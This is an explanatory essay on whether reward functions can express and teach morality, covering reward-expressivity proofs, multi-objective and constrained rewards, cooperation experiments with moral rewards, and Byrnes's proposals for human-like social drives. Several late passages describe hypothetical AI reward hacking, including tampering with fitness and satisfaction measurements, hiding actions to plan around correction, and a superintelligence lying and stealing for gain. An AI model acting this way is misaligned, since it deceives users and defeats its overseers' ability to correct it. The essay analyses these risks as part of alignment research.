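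The left side adds the totals of the two equal policies, and the right side adds those of the two unequal ones. If both equal policies had higher totals than both unequal ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal because they add the same four numbers. This remains true if the second reward is discounted, because *c* and *d* shrink by the same factor on both sides.

If the designer rewarded leniency both times, the judge would treat the two offenders alike, but the reward would require leniency rather than equality. If a colleague had already sentenced the first offender severely, this judge would still be lenient to the second.

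The difficulty disappears if the judge remembers the first sentence. If the state at the second decision includes what the first offender received, the reward can be 1 when the second sentence matches it and 0 when it doesn't. Both equal policies then earn 1 and both unequal ones earn 0. The reward is still a single number and still depends only on the current state and action. A human judge would also have to remember the earlier case to treat like cases alike, so the proof doesn't distinguish people from reward learners. It does show that what a reward can express depends on what the learner's state contains. Promises, debts, gratitude and forgiveness all depend on the past, so a moral learner needs a state that records the relevant parts of it.

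Abel and colleagues give the memory required as one reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are practical. After 20 sentences, each lenient or severe, there are 2²⁰ possible histories, more than a million. To treat identical offenders alike, though, the judge needs only a summary of whether the sentences so far were all lenient, all severe or mixed. The reward doesn't provide that summary or identify which offenders count as identical, so somebody, or the learner itself, has to do both.

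Abel and colleagues also tested whether such cases are rare. They generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks had no suitable reward under nearly all the conditions they tried. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random tasks are not moral ones, but many moral requirements also permit very different policies, as long as a person sticks to one of them.

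### Preferences that a single number leaves out

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions about what the hypothesis means, a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk, and the fifth concerns how earlier and later outcomes combine.

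Two of the axioms matter especially for morality. *Completeness* requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them, although someone torn between pursuing a vocation and caring for a sick parent may be able to do neither. *Continuity* excludes absolute priorities. Suppose a taxi driver would rather earn £20 than stay at home, and would rather stay at home than kill a pedestrian. Continuity requires that the driver accept some sufficiently small risk of killing a pedestrian to earn the £20. Anyone who thinks that no sum of money can justify any risk to life violates the axiom.

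Yet such a person could hardly drive, and most people do. In the shock experiments, too, people mostly behaved as if enough money could make up for a stranger's pain. Continuity therefore conflicts more with the principles people sincerely state than with how they act, and a model of moral cognition has to account for both the principles and the behavior. In response to the axioms, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends being open to other languages for describing an agent's goals.

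One alternative is to give the agent several rewards. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that people have many objectives, including food, safety, fairness and loyalty, and that squeezing them into one number loses information. The usual way to combine objectives is to weight them and add them up, which can exclude reasonable compromises. Imagine a friend who asks what you thought of a poor performance:

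| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Tact | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Tact has a lower average score than criticism or flattery, and no other weights would make it the highest. If honesty has a weight of *w* and kindness has a weight of 1 − *w*, criticism scores 10*w* and flattery scores 10(1 − *w*). One of these scores is always at least 5, while tact always scores 4.

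A defender of single rewards can replace the weighted sum with the lower of the two scores, which is also a single number. This works for one conversation, but over two, someone might care about the balance of the whole friendship. By that standard, being blunt once and flattering once, which gives totals of 10 and 10, beats being tactful twice, which gives 8 and 8. But if the reward is the lower score in each conversation, the first plan earns 0 and the second earns 8. The designer could again fix this with memory, by adding running totals to the state and rewarding the balance at the end.

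Separate rewards also let an agent change its priorities without starting again. An agent that has learned about honesty and kindness separately can adapt at once when kindness becomes more important. People seem to do something similar when they track money and shocks separately. Vamplew and colleagues also point to the body, where pain needs an immediate response but hunger can wait for hours. They accept that the vmPFC may compare such needs in a "common currency", but stress that the relative value of each need changes with circumstances. However, a single reward function can also depend on how hungry the agent is if hunger is part of the state, which weakens this evidence against a single reward.

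The main reply is that an agent with one reward could construct the others internally. Evolution did something like this, since selection for reproductive success produced animals with separate rewards for eating, companionship and much else. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but think building in several rewards is more practical than hoping the agent will develop them itself. They also concede that such practical concerns don't refute the "reward is enough" hypothesis. A neural network might well learn to track kindness if that helped it predict its reward, but nothing in its training would lead it to track a value that has no bearing on its reward. An agent with many rewards still has to choose one action, so it must eventually rank its options.

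### Duties as constraints

Duties seem to work differently from objectives, because a person who has promised not to lie isn't supposed to lie whenever the benefit is large enough. Engineers can represent this by separating the task from the duty. The agent then has to

maximise E[task reward], subject to E[number of violations] ≤ c

where E is the expected value and *c* is the number of violations that the designer will tolerate. With a penalty of 10 for each lie, an agent will tell any lie that gains it 12. With *c* at 0, it will tell none.

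However, a limit of 0 rules out any action that carries even a tiny risk of a violation, and it leaves no permitted action when two duties conflict. A higher limit permits some violations. An agent that may tell one lie a month will save it for when lying gains it the most reward, which isn't how an honest person thinks. If a lie could never gain the agent more than 9, a penalty of 10 would prevent lying just as well as the constraint, but the designer would have to know that maximum in advance.

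A strict order of values avoids having to decide how much of some other good would justify breaking a duty. The agent does as well as it can on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering in general. But people don't rank their duties so rigidly. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, recall the example of someone who can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner. The child obviously comes first, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare, and a fixed order can't allow for both.

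Some requirements concern what could happen as well as what does happen. A nurse should leave a patient free to go home, and a locked door breaches that duty even if the patient never tries the handle. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) calls such tasks "modal" and works out when a Markov reward can express them. It does the same for tasks that involve several objectives or attitudes to risk. A designer could penalise locked doors, but would need a different penalty wherever something other than a lock kept patients in.

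### When does the behaviour count as moral?

An agent might behave well without behaving morally. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that calling its behaviour moral requires a standard distinct from the agent's self-interest. In reinforcement learning, that means a separate moral reward function. An action is then morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward, whatever else the agent gains from it.

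Knoks and Slavkovik apply this test to Noothigattu and colleagues' version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the program learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The program switches between a policy for scoring points and one learned from the demonstrations. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards behind the second policy mix points with penalties for eating ghosts, so there is no purely moral standard for calling either policy right.

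Passing the test is not much of an achievement, however. In 2016 Abel, MacGlashan and Littman described an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It learns to ask first, then act on the answer. This agent has a distinct moral reward function, but as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, that function makes killing right if the answer is "kill". A separate moral reward makes it meaningful to call behaviour moral, but it doesn't guarantee that the morality resembles ours.

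Requiring a separate moral reward function may also be too strict a test for people. When a child stops grabbing toys because crying is unpleasant to hear, the same feeling promotes both the child's own comfort and the other child's welfare. If the brain has no separate moral reward, an observer can still judge the child's behavior by a moral standard, but can't find that standard in the child's reward function. The requirement is therefore more useful as advice to designers than as a description of human moral cognition.

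Knoks and Slavkovik make the more important point that a single number does not preserve the separate reasons it combines. People cite such reasons to explain their moral verdicts. Someone who rightly misses a promised dinner with a friend because a child is in danger can cite the danger as the reason, and can still feel that they owe the friend an apology because of the promise. An agent with a single reward could still represent promises and dangers in its model of the world, but saying that it maximised the reward would be a poor explanation of why it broke a promise.

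### Expressing, specifying and learning a moral reward

Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep secrets. If the agent's state doesn't record that a friend told it something in confidence, no Markov reward can distinguish betraying the friend from passing on ordinary news. More training or computing power won't help. The impossibility proofs concern such failures, which the designer can often prevent by changing the state or the form of the goal.

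Once the state includes the record, a suitable reward may exist, but someone has to find it. That means deciding whether it is a betrayal to tell a doctor who could save the friend's life, or to say nothing while someone else guesses correctly, and how bad a careless hint is. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put a "meaningful dollar figure" on a robot's scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and a breach of confidence is harder to value than either. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the designer must first supply the acceptable policies and a complete description of the environment. Even 20 situations with three possible actions in each allow about 3.5 billion policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one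 that works in all of them, so a reward that protects confidences in an office might fail in a hospital.

Even with a perfect reward, an agent could take too long to learn. An agent learning not to betray its friends can't practise on hundreds of them, and those it betrays may find out years later or never. More frequent rewards can help. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of taste, which rewards an animal for eating long before it benefits from the nutrients. Guilt might similarly make someone feel bad when they are about to repeat a friend's secret, before the friend finds out.

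## Experiments with artificial agents given moral rewards

A designer can build a small artificial world with one moral problem in it and study what an agent learns there, even without being able to specify a reward for keeping every kind of secret. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas proposes doing this with a *gridworld*, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square and learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Suppose the agent has 10 coins to divide with a stranger, and keeps nine if it steps on one square but five if it steps on another. By varying the amounts, an experimenter could measure how much the agent will give up to be fair and compare this with what people give up in economic experiments.

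Haas thinks such work would help with what she calls the translation problem, or how to put insights about human norms and values into a form machines can use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, she argues that the mind attaches value to abstract things such as equality and justice as well as to food and fire. If so, a machine that learns values already has the right kind of mechanism. But it would still need to recognise fair dealing outside the gridworld, where no designer has marked what counts as fair.

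Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that machines could learn ethics much as children do. Infants spend months trying to predict what the people around them will do, which leads them to model other people's goals and, later, their beliefs. By nine months they can infer someone's goal from behaviour, and in their second year they try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without being promised a reward. Railton suggests that a general learner needs only a few starting tendencies to get this far, such as curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate until experience teaches otherwise. A machine could watch people for many hours and then work alongside them. A self-driving car, for example, might learn how forceful and how deferential to be in a crowded car park.

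The weak point is the step from predicting people to caring about them. Railton thinks an ethical machine need not share people's feelings, but it must give their goals weight for their own sake, and being able to predict people doesn't make it do so. He replies that concern for others and intelligence tend to develop together. People with psychopathy are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves, and a community learns more when its members share what they know. But he accepts that manipulative people can do well by exploiting such a community. A machine may therefore need some concern for others from the start, and most experimenters have built it into the reward by hand.

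### When cooperation becomes the better choice

In a *social dilemma*, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses a version in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player therefore gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does.

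An experimenter can change this by adding a moral term to the reward:

R = own payoff + w × moral term

If the moral term is the partner's payoff, this is the same sum that describes vicarious reward in people. The agent's reward then depends on the weight *w* as follows:

| Weight *w* | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
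|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4 | 3.5 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so it becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds 0.5. The threshold varies between games. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) derive the conditions under which players can escape a dilemma, using a related measure of how strongly a game's payoffs encourage selfish play.

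An agent above the threshold cooperates even with a partner who always defects. An agent that dislikes inequality strongly enough cooperates only with those who cooperate, which is closer to how many people behave. Suppose the agent loses β for every point by which it is ahead of its partner, and α for every point by which it is behind. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 4 − 3β and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent does better to cooperate once β exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 − 3α and defecting is worth 2, so the agent always defects.

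Even a selfish agent may have reason to cooperate if the game repeats. Suppose its partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + 18 = 22. Cooperation is therefore weak evidence that an agent's reward contains anything moral.

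### Guilt and envy in a shared orchard

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of inequality in two five-player video games. They describe the dislike of being ahead as a simple model of guilt and the dislike of being behind as one of envy. Because players rarely collect rewards at the same moment, each agent compared running totals in which rewards counted for less as they got older.

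In both games an apple is worth 1. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and each player earns more if another does it. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers. Players can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the target.

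Ordinary selfish learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better, with two of them regularly clearing the waste. Envy did not help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five could preserve the orchard by fining players who took too much. With α at 5, the value that worked best, an agent whose total is 10 below one other player's loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5, because the formula divides α by the number of other players. Fining that player takes 1 from the agent's own reward and closes the gap. The group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

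Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt and envy signals, and the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the signals helped by penalising harmful behaviour while it was happening. An agent that strips a patch is rewarded immediately but suffers the consequences much later, when it may be unable to connect them with what it did.

The agents here learned to clean and to fine, although the reward had no term for either, and they learned to divide the labour. But the designers gave them the dislike of inequality, and it produced some behaviour that few people would call moral. In a simpler game, an agent with fewer apples could press a button to remove the apples that a richer player had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it although they gained nothing. In another game, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples, as most people do with money in similar laboratory games.

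Equality is also a crude measure of fairness when players' positions differ, a problem that *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see everyone's running total, whereas people usually have to guess how others are doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) takes on the harder task of getting agents to cooperate without observing each other's rewards.

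### Rewards based on moral theories

Tennant and colleagues compared rewards based on several moral theories. A utilitarian agent received the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological (duty-based) agent lost 5 if it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. One "virtue" agent received more reward the more equal the payoffs were, and another received 5 for every act of kindness, which meant cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives:

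| Outcome | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the partner defects | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | −5 or 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 4 | −5 or 0 | 1 | 0 |

These rewards replaced the agent's own payoff instead of adding to it, so the moral agents had no selfish reward to weigh against the moral one. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds, and each agent chose its move based only on what both had done in the previous round. The researchers ran each pairing 100 times in each of three games: the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma (where the worst outcome is that nobody volunteers) and the stag hunt (where cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too).

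By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents always cooperated with each other in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated with selfish agents, which exploited them in every run. Pairs of equality agents, however, ended up defecting against each other in half the runs of the prisoner's dilemma, which gives them a perfect score for equality. Equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, although Tennant and colleagues found that the equality agents slowly learned to cooperate with much longer training.

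The kind agent learned only that cooperating earns a reward of 5, a value its designers chose. The utilitarian agent is less impressive than it looks, even though its reward is not defined in terms of cooperation, because in all three games cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the partner does. An agent that maximizes the total payoff will therefore behave identically to one that simply favors cooperating, and these games cannot distinguish them.

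The deontological agent's generosity to selfish partners is odder. Its rule permits defecting against a defector, and its reward is 0 whether it does so or not. All its action values start at 0, so against a partner that always defects, cooperating and defecting stay tied. The agent probably kept cooperating because of how the program broke ties, not because it had learned anything about duty.

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023) places agents given moral rewards between machines that follow hand-written rules and machines that infer morality entirely from human behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi favour this middle position because people can read the moral principle while the agent still learns how to apply it. This is a sensible way to build a controllable machine, but as a model of human moral cognition it doesn't explain where people get their moral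 principles.

### Respect for property

People often respect property even when taking it would do more good than harm. Shiravand and André (2024), in *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, investigated whether agents that only learn values could come to do the same. In each round, one agent is the producer and decides whether to make something. The other is the scrounger and decides whether to take it. Some invented payoffs with the same structure as theirs are:

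| What happens | Producer | Scrounger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is made | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The scrounger leaves the product | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The scrounger takes the product | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When both agents counted only their own payoffs, they mostly stopped producing. When both counted their combined payoff, the producer produced and the scrounger took the product. When a selfish producer was paired with a scrounger that counted the combined payoff, production stopped if the agents credited each payoff only to their latest action. If they also credited it to their earlier choices as scroungers, the producer usually ended up producing and the scrounger leaving the product alone, as if they respected private property.

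Taking the product gives a total of 5 instead of 4, so a scrounger that counts the total should prefer to take it. But a selfish producer who keeps losing the product will stop making it, and the total then falls to 2. The scrounger can learn to leave the product alone because of this later loss. A learner that responds only to consequences can therefore appear to obey a rule, provided it takes enough of them into account. This weakens the argument that reward learning can't produce duties, although people may respect property for other reasons.

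In a second study, selfish agents learned the value of strategies that specified what to do in both roles. Since the agents swap roles at random, producing and taking earns an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 for producing and leaving and 1 for not producing. The agents learned to produce and take. When the researchers changed the scrounger's payoff so that leaving gave the higher total, the agents learned to leave. In the example, cutting the payoff for taking from 5 to 3 would lower the average for producing and taking to 1.5, below the 2 for producing and leaving.

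Here selfish rewards led to the best outcome for both agents, but the moral idea was in the learning rule rather than the reward function. If an agent's strategy was to produce and then leave the product when its turn came to scrounge, but its partner took the product, the agent updated the value of "produce and take". The value of a strategy therefore depended on what happens when both players follow it, which is close to the question "what if everyone did that?"

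### Raising the cost of helping

Cooperation can come from many sources, so in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) put into practice the idea of testing an agent's motives by making it give up more to help. They adapted the set-up from experiments in which toddlers had to put down a fun toy to help an adult.

Their gridworld has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick and digest any fruit but cannot tell red from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted an act of helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, so that a tall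 agent that went to help spent longer without eating.

The tall agent's reward included the guilt term from Hughes and colleagues:

R = own reward − β × max(own running total − partner's running total, 0)

The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 squares wide, then tested them on deserts up to 20 squares wide. The agent with the highest β consistently helped most as the desert grew wider, and the agent with the lowest β stopped helping altogether once helping reduced its own reward.

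The agents had to discover how to help their partners, but they could instead have avoided guilt by eating less and leaving their partners hungry. In this formula, a fruit adds 1 to the running total when the agent eats it, and that addition shrinks by 2.5% per step, so it sums to 40 over all later steps. For an agent that stays ahead of its partner, eating a fruit worth 1 can therefore add as much as 0.75 × 40 = 30 in guilt.

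But the results follow the order of β, which the researchers chose, so the experiment is better evidence that the test can detect a difference in motive than that any of the agents is moral. Mao and colleagues say that an agent might keep helping because it is inflexible about everything, so the test must be repeated with a morally neutral behaviour before anyone can draw a conclusion. They also doubt that their agents would act differently if the short agent were absent.

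### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

MoralityGym moves from sharing fruit to trolley problems. Rosen and colleagues score each agent against a ranked list of norms, with weights so unequal that a small improvement on a higher norm counts for more than perfect obedience to all the lower ones. In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it towards three others or pushes one person in front of it. With two norms, "do not harm anyone by pushing" and "minimise deaths", the higher norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1. Their formula then gives these scores:

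| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Turn the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Agents with high scores can therefore differ greatly. When not pushing is the top priority, letting two more people die lowers an agent's score by only 0.002. In one self-sacrifice scenario, the best agent scored 0.996, but an agent that moved at random scored 0.955.

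In the ordinary switch case, with minimising human deaths as the highest norm, an agent that learned only from the task reward scored 0.037, well below the random agent's 0.297. The task was to reach a goal quickly and unharmed, so the agent gained nothing by stopping for the lever. One "safe" learning method, which limits total norm violations, scored 0.890, while another safe method scored only 0.024. The best agent scored 0.935. It used the same basic algorithm as the task-reward agent but lost reward whenever it violated a norm.

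That comparison suggests the failures came largely from the reward and the way the "safe" methods handled limits, rather than from learning by reward itself. But the penalties came from the same ranked list as the scores. The designers had already decided that pushing is worse than letting people die, or the reverse, and the agent had to find actions that fitted their decision. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out emotion, development and social context. It also does not allow for tragic dilemmas, in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

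### New partners and new games

Many of these agents did well only with partners like themselves. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents could be exploited, and kept cooperating only when almost everyone else in the population was also a guilty agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennant and colleagues' kindest agents always lost to selfish ones. People also get exploited, but they usually notice and stop cooperating. An agent that gets the same reward for kindness whoever benefits has no reason to learn to stop cooperating with exploiters.

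New games are a harder test. The simple agents in the prisoner's dilemma stored only eight numbers, a value for each of two actions after each of four possible outcomes of the previous round. They could use these values in another game only if someone specified which of its moves counted as cooperating. A language model can read a description of a new game, so what it learns from moral rewards in one game might carry over to others.

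Tennant and colleagues later trained language models in this way, and the models applied what they had learned to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to prove that the models had generalised. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. Exploitation may also remain a problem, since *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints made language models more cooperative but easier for selfish agents to exploit.

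*Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test. The researchers trained a language model with moral rewards on games described only in numbers, without moral language. In unrelated interactive environments, the model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a moral reward can teach something beyond the game in which the agent receives it. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which a group contributes to a shared pot, not after games of reciprocity between pairs. The games also had to be the right difficulty for the model. Because the model had already learned from human writing, the reward may have strengthened an existing tendency instead of creating a new one.

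This kind of training may not require reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) started from formulas for a selfish player and a moral one, calculated the best choices for each, and trained GPT-4o to copy them. The model did not need to find the right actions by trial and error, and the designers again supplied the moral preferences.

Researchers could test what agents have learned with a game in which cooperation is wrong. For example, two shopkeepers who agree to keep their prices high both profit at their customers' expense. An agent that had learned to weigh the interests of everyone affected should break the agreement, while one that had learned only to cooperate with its partner would keep it.

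## Proposals to copy human social drives into a reward function

The designers of these agents wrote each moral reward for a small game. Steve Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's steering subsystem explains how learned ideas could trigger innate reactions, wants a reward function that would make a learner kind in situations nobody foresaw, and he is looking for one in human social drives. He has in mind a future machine that learns the way he thinks the human cortex does, through a kind of model-based reinforcement learning. Programmers could give this machine any reward function they liked, and Byrnes thinks their choice would be the main factor in whether it cared about anyone.

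### Callousness as the default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) of this kind would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. It would not care whether people lived or died, much as most of us don't care about bacteria.

Byrnes's argument depends on the difference between learning a fact and coming to want something. A learner with no social drives sees a man queue and get an ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that the man wanted some. If it wants ice cream too, it will join the queue, but it has no reason to queue just because other people do. A better theory of mind would not give it one, since soldiers use theory of mind on people they are about to kill. Most people feel some pull to act as others do, especially people they admire, and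 Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward.

If following a cooperative norm is rewarded in 95% of situations and breaking it is rewarded in the other 5%, Byrnes expects a capable learner to tell the situations apart rather than acquire a general habit of following the norm. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he disputes Millidge's theory that empathy begins when a learner responds to another's pain as if it were its own. He points out that people can feel quite differently about tofu and feta despite their similarities.

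Rewarding a robot directly for following a norm may not help either. Byrnes expects that if programmers press a reward button whenever they notice the robot following a rule, the robot will want them to notice it following rules.

Byrnes is right that predicting people does not make a learner care about them, which was also the weak point in Railton's proposal. The prediction about the other 5% is less certain. A model-free learner that never breaks a norm may never discover that breaking it brings more reward, like the child who never grabs a toy again. But a model-based learner could foresee the gain without breaking the norm first, so the prediction becomes more plausible as the learner gets better at planning.

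### The dispute over the "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, are more optimistic. In a 2025 preprint, they predicted an "era of experience" in which agents would learn mainly from their own actions instead of from human data. The rewards would come from measurable quantities such as profits, exam results and heart rates. A neural network would choose and combine these to suit each user. For someone who wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's satisfaction would help correct the combination.

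Byrnes agrees that powerful agents will learn from experience, but he thinks every reward on this list would lead to dangerous behaviour in an agent good enough at planning. An agent rewarded for fitness measurements might force its user to exercise forever. Silver answers that people would show distress and the system would adapt its reward. Byrnes considers this inadequate because the agent could plan around the correction, for example by hiding its actions.

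Suppose honest coaching scores 8 for steps and 7 for satisfaction, while tampering with both measurements scores 10 for each. If steps have a weight of *w* and satisfaction 1 − *w*, tampering scores 10 and coaching at most 8, so no adjustment of the weights makes coaching the better choice. The programmers could add a third measurement that detects tampering, but then the agent would have a reason to defeat that one too.

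This is a strong objection to using the proposal to control agents that can outwit their programmers, but it is much weaker for today's agents, because programmers can usually see what has gone wrong and change the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will keep working for a while. He admits that he has no finished alternative, though he thinks one probably exists, since some very capable people are kind.

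### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Silver and Sutton's rewards depend on measurements of the world. Byrnes thinks that human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a brain circuit that works roughly as follows:

1. Innate detectors respond to a human face, voice or way of walking. They switch on a signal that means "I am thinking about another person".
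2. Learned predictors come to switch on the same signal when the other person is absent.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the learner's own bodily feelings. The brain then treats any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's.
4. The hypothalamus and brainstem convert that feeling into a reward.

A simplified formula for the last step is

reward = f × a × x

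Here *x* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and *a* is how strongly the thought of that person arouses the learner, which reflects how important the person seems. The parameter *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If *x* is −5 and *a* is 0.8, the reward is −4 for a friend (*f* = 1) and +4 for an enemy (*f* = −1). The circuit can therefore produce spite, which the harm-aversion model could not represent. If the same distress belongs to a friendly stranger who seems unimportant (*a* = 0.1), the reward is only −0.5.

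In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| The other person is | Thinking about something else | Thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | *Sympathy Reward*: the friend's pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: the friend's good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| An enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: the enemy's suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: upsetting the enemy feels good |

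Sympathy Reward responds to what the learner believes as well as what it sees or hears. In Byrnes's theory, a child who grabs a toy and runs out of earshot still finds it unpleasant to think that the other child is crying, just as people feel nervous when told there is a spider behind them. He suggests that the brain stops updating some of its predictors while a person is only imagining something, so imagining a spider without meeting one doesn't erase the fear.

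The child can still avoid the discomfort by thinking about something else. Byrnes accepts that Sympathy Reward gives people a motive to ignore suffering, and even to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant or less than a person. He thinks people resist this motive partly because of Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine others admiring their compassion.

According to *Social drives 2* (2025), Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. It can also reward them when they only imagine someone's approval. Byrnes suggests that most people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that we sometimes call the resulting feeling pride. Someone whose friends admire honesty could feel proud of telling the truth even when no one will check. This might be why people keep promises to the dying, which is hard to explain by the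 benefits of a good reputation.

One reader objected that Approval Reward cannot explain how people first came to punish those who break norms. If nobody punishes dishonesty, punishing it does not show others that you value honesty, so it earns no approval. Byrnes replied that this happens in two stages. First, people get angry at those who obstruct them, as two sisters may when they want different dinners. Everyone learns from such cases that people get angry at what they think is bad. In the second stage, getting angry at a liar becomes a way to show that you value honesty. This is plausible, but Byrnes has not worked out how the circuit switches from treating someone as a friend to treating them as an enemy when they obstruct you.

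If the theory is right, a fairly small set of innate circuits leads to compassion, pride and many different norms. The reward function would then be much simpler than the moral capacity that people learn from it, as an interesting argument for reward learning requires. But Byrnes's reward function contains learned predictors, so a programmer could not write all of it in advance, and part of it would have to develop as the machine learned about people.

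### Building the drives into a machine

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes leaving out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward by keeping *f* positive for everyone. Sympathy for victims could still give a machine without spite a reason to oppose bullies. However, the circuit works by simulating what others feel, and a machine that never felt spite might simulate spiteful people badly. Byrnes therefore thinks it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

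Steven Byrnes would include both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward because Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous. A powerful machine whose only goal was to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward should discourage this, since most people would hate the plan and the machine would be rewarded for their approval.

The programmers would also need to connect the reward to the machine's concepts of human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the machine learn these concepts by watching people, perhaps in online videos, after which the programmers would find and label them inside the network. Ordinary software could detect faces and speech, and conversations with chosen people could supply the approval. But nobody has a complete model of human emotions, and labels that were correct at first could become misleading as the machine's concepts changed.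 If the programmers kept updating the labels, the machine might eventually find situations in which the labels led to rewards for the wrong thing.

### Three ways the plan could fail

The machine might be indifferent to people, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People make both kinds of mistake, and they can start to care about bees when their friends do. Byrnes would tune the machine to care specifically about people and to protect animals to the extent that people want it to. This would make its behaviour easier to control, but it would also tie the treatment of animals to human preferences, whereas a child who refuses meat when the rest of the family eats it does not base concern for animals on what other people want.

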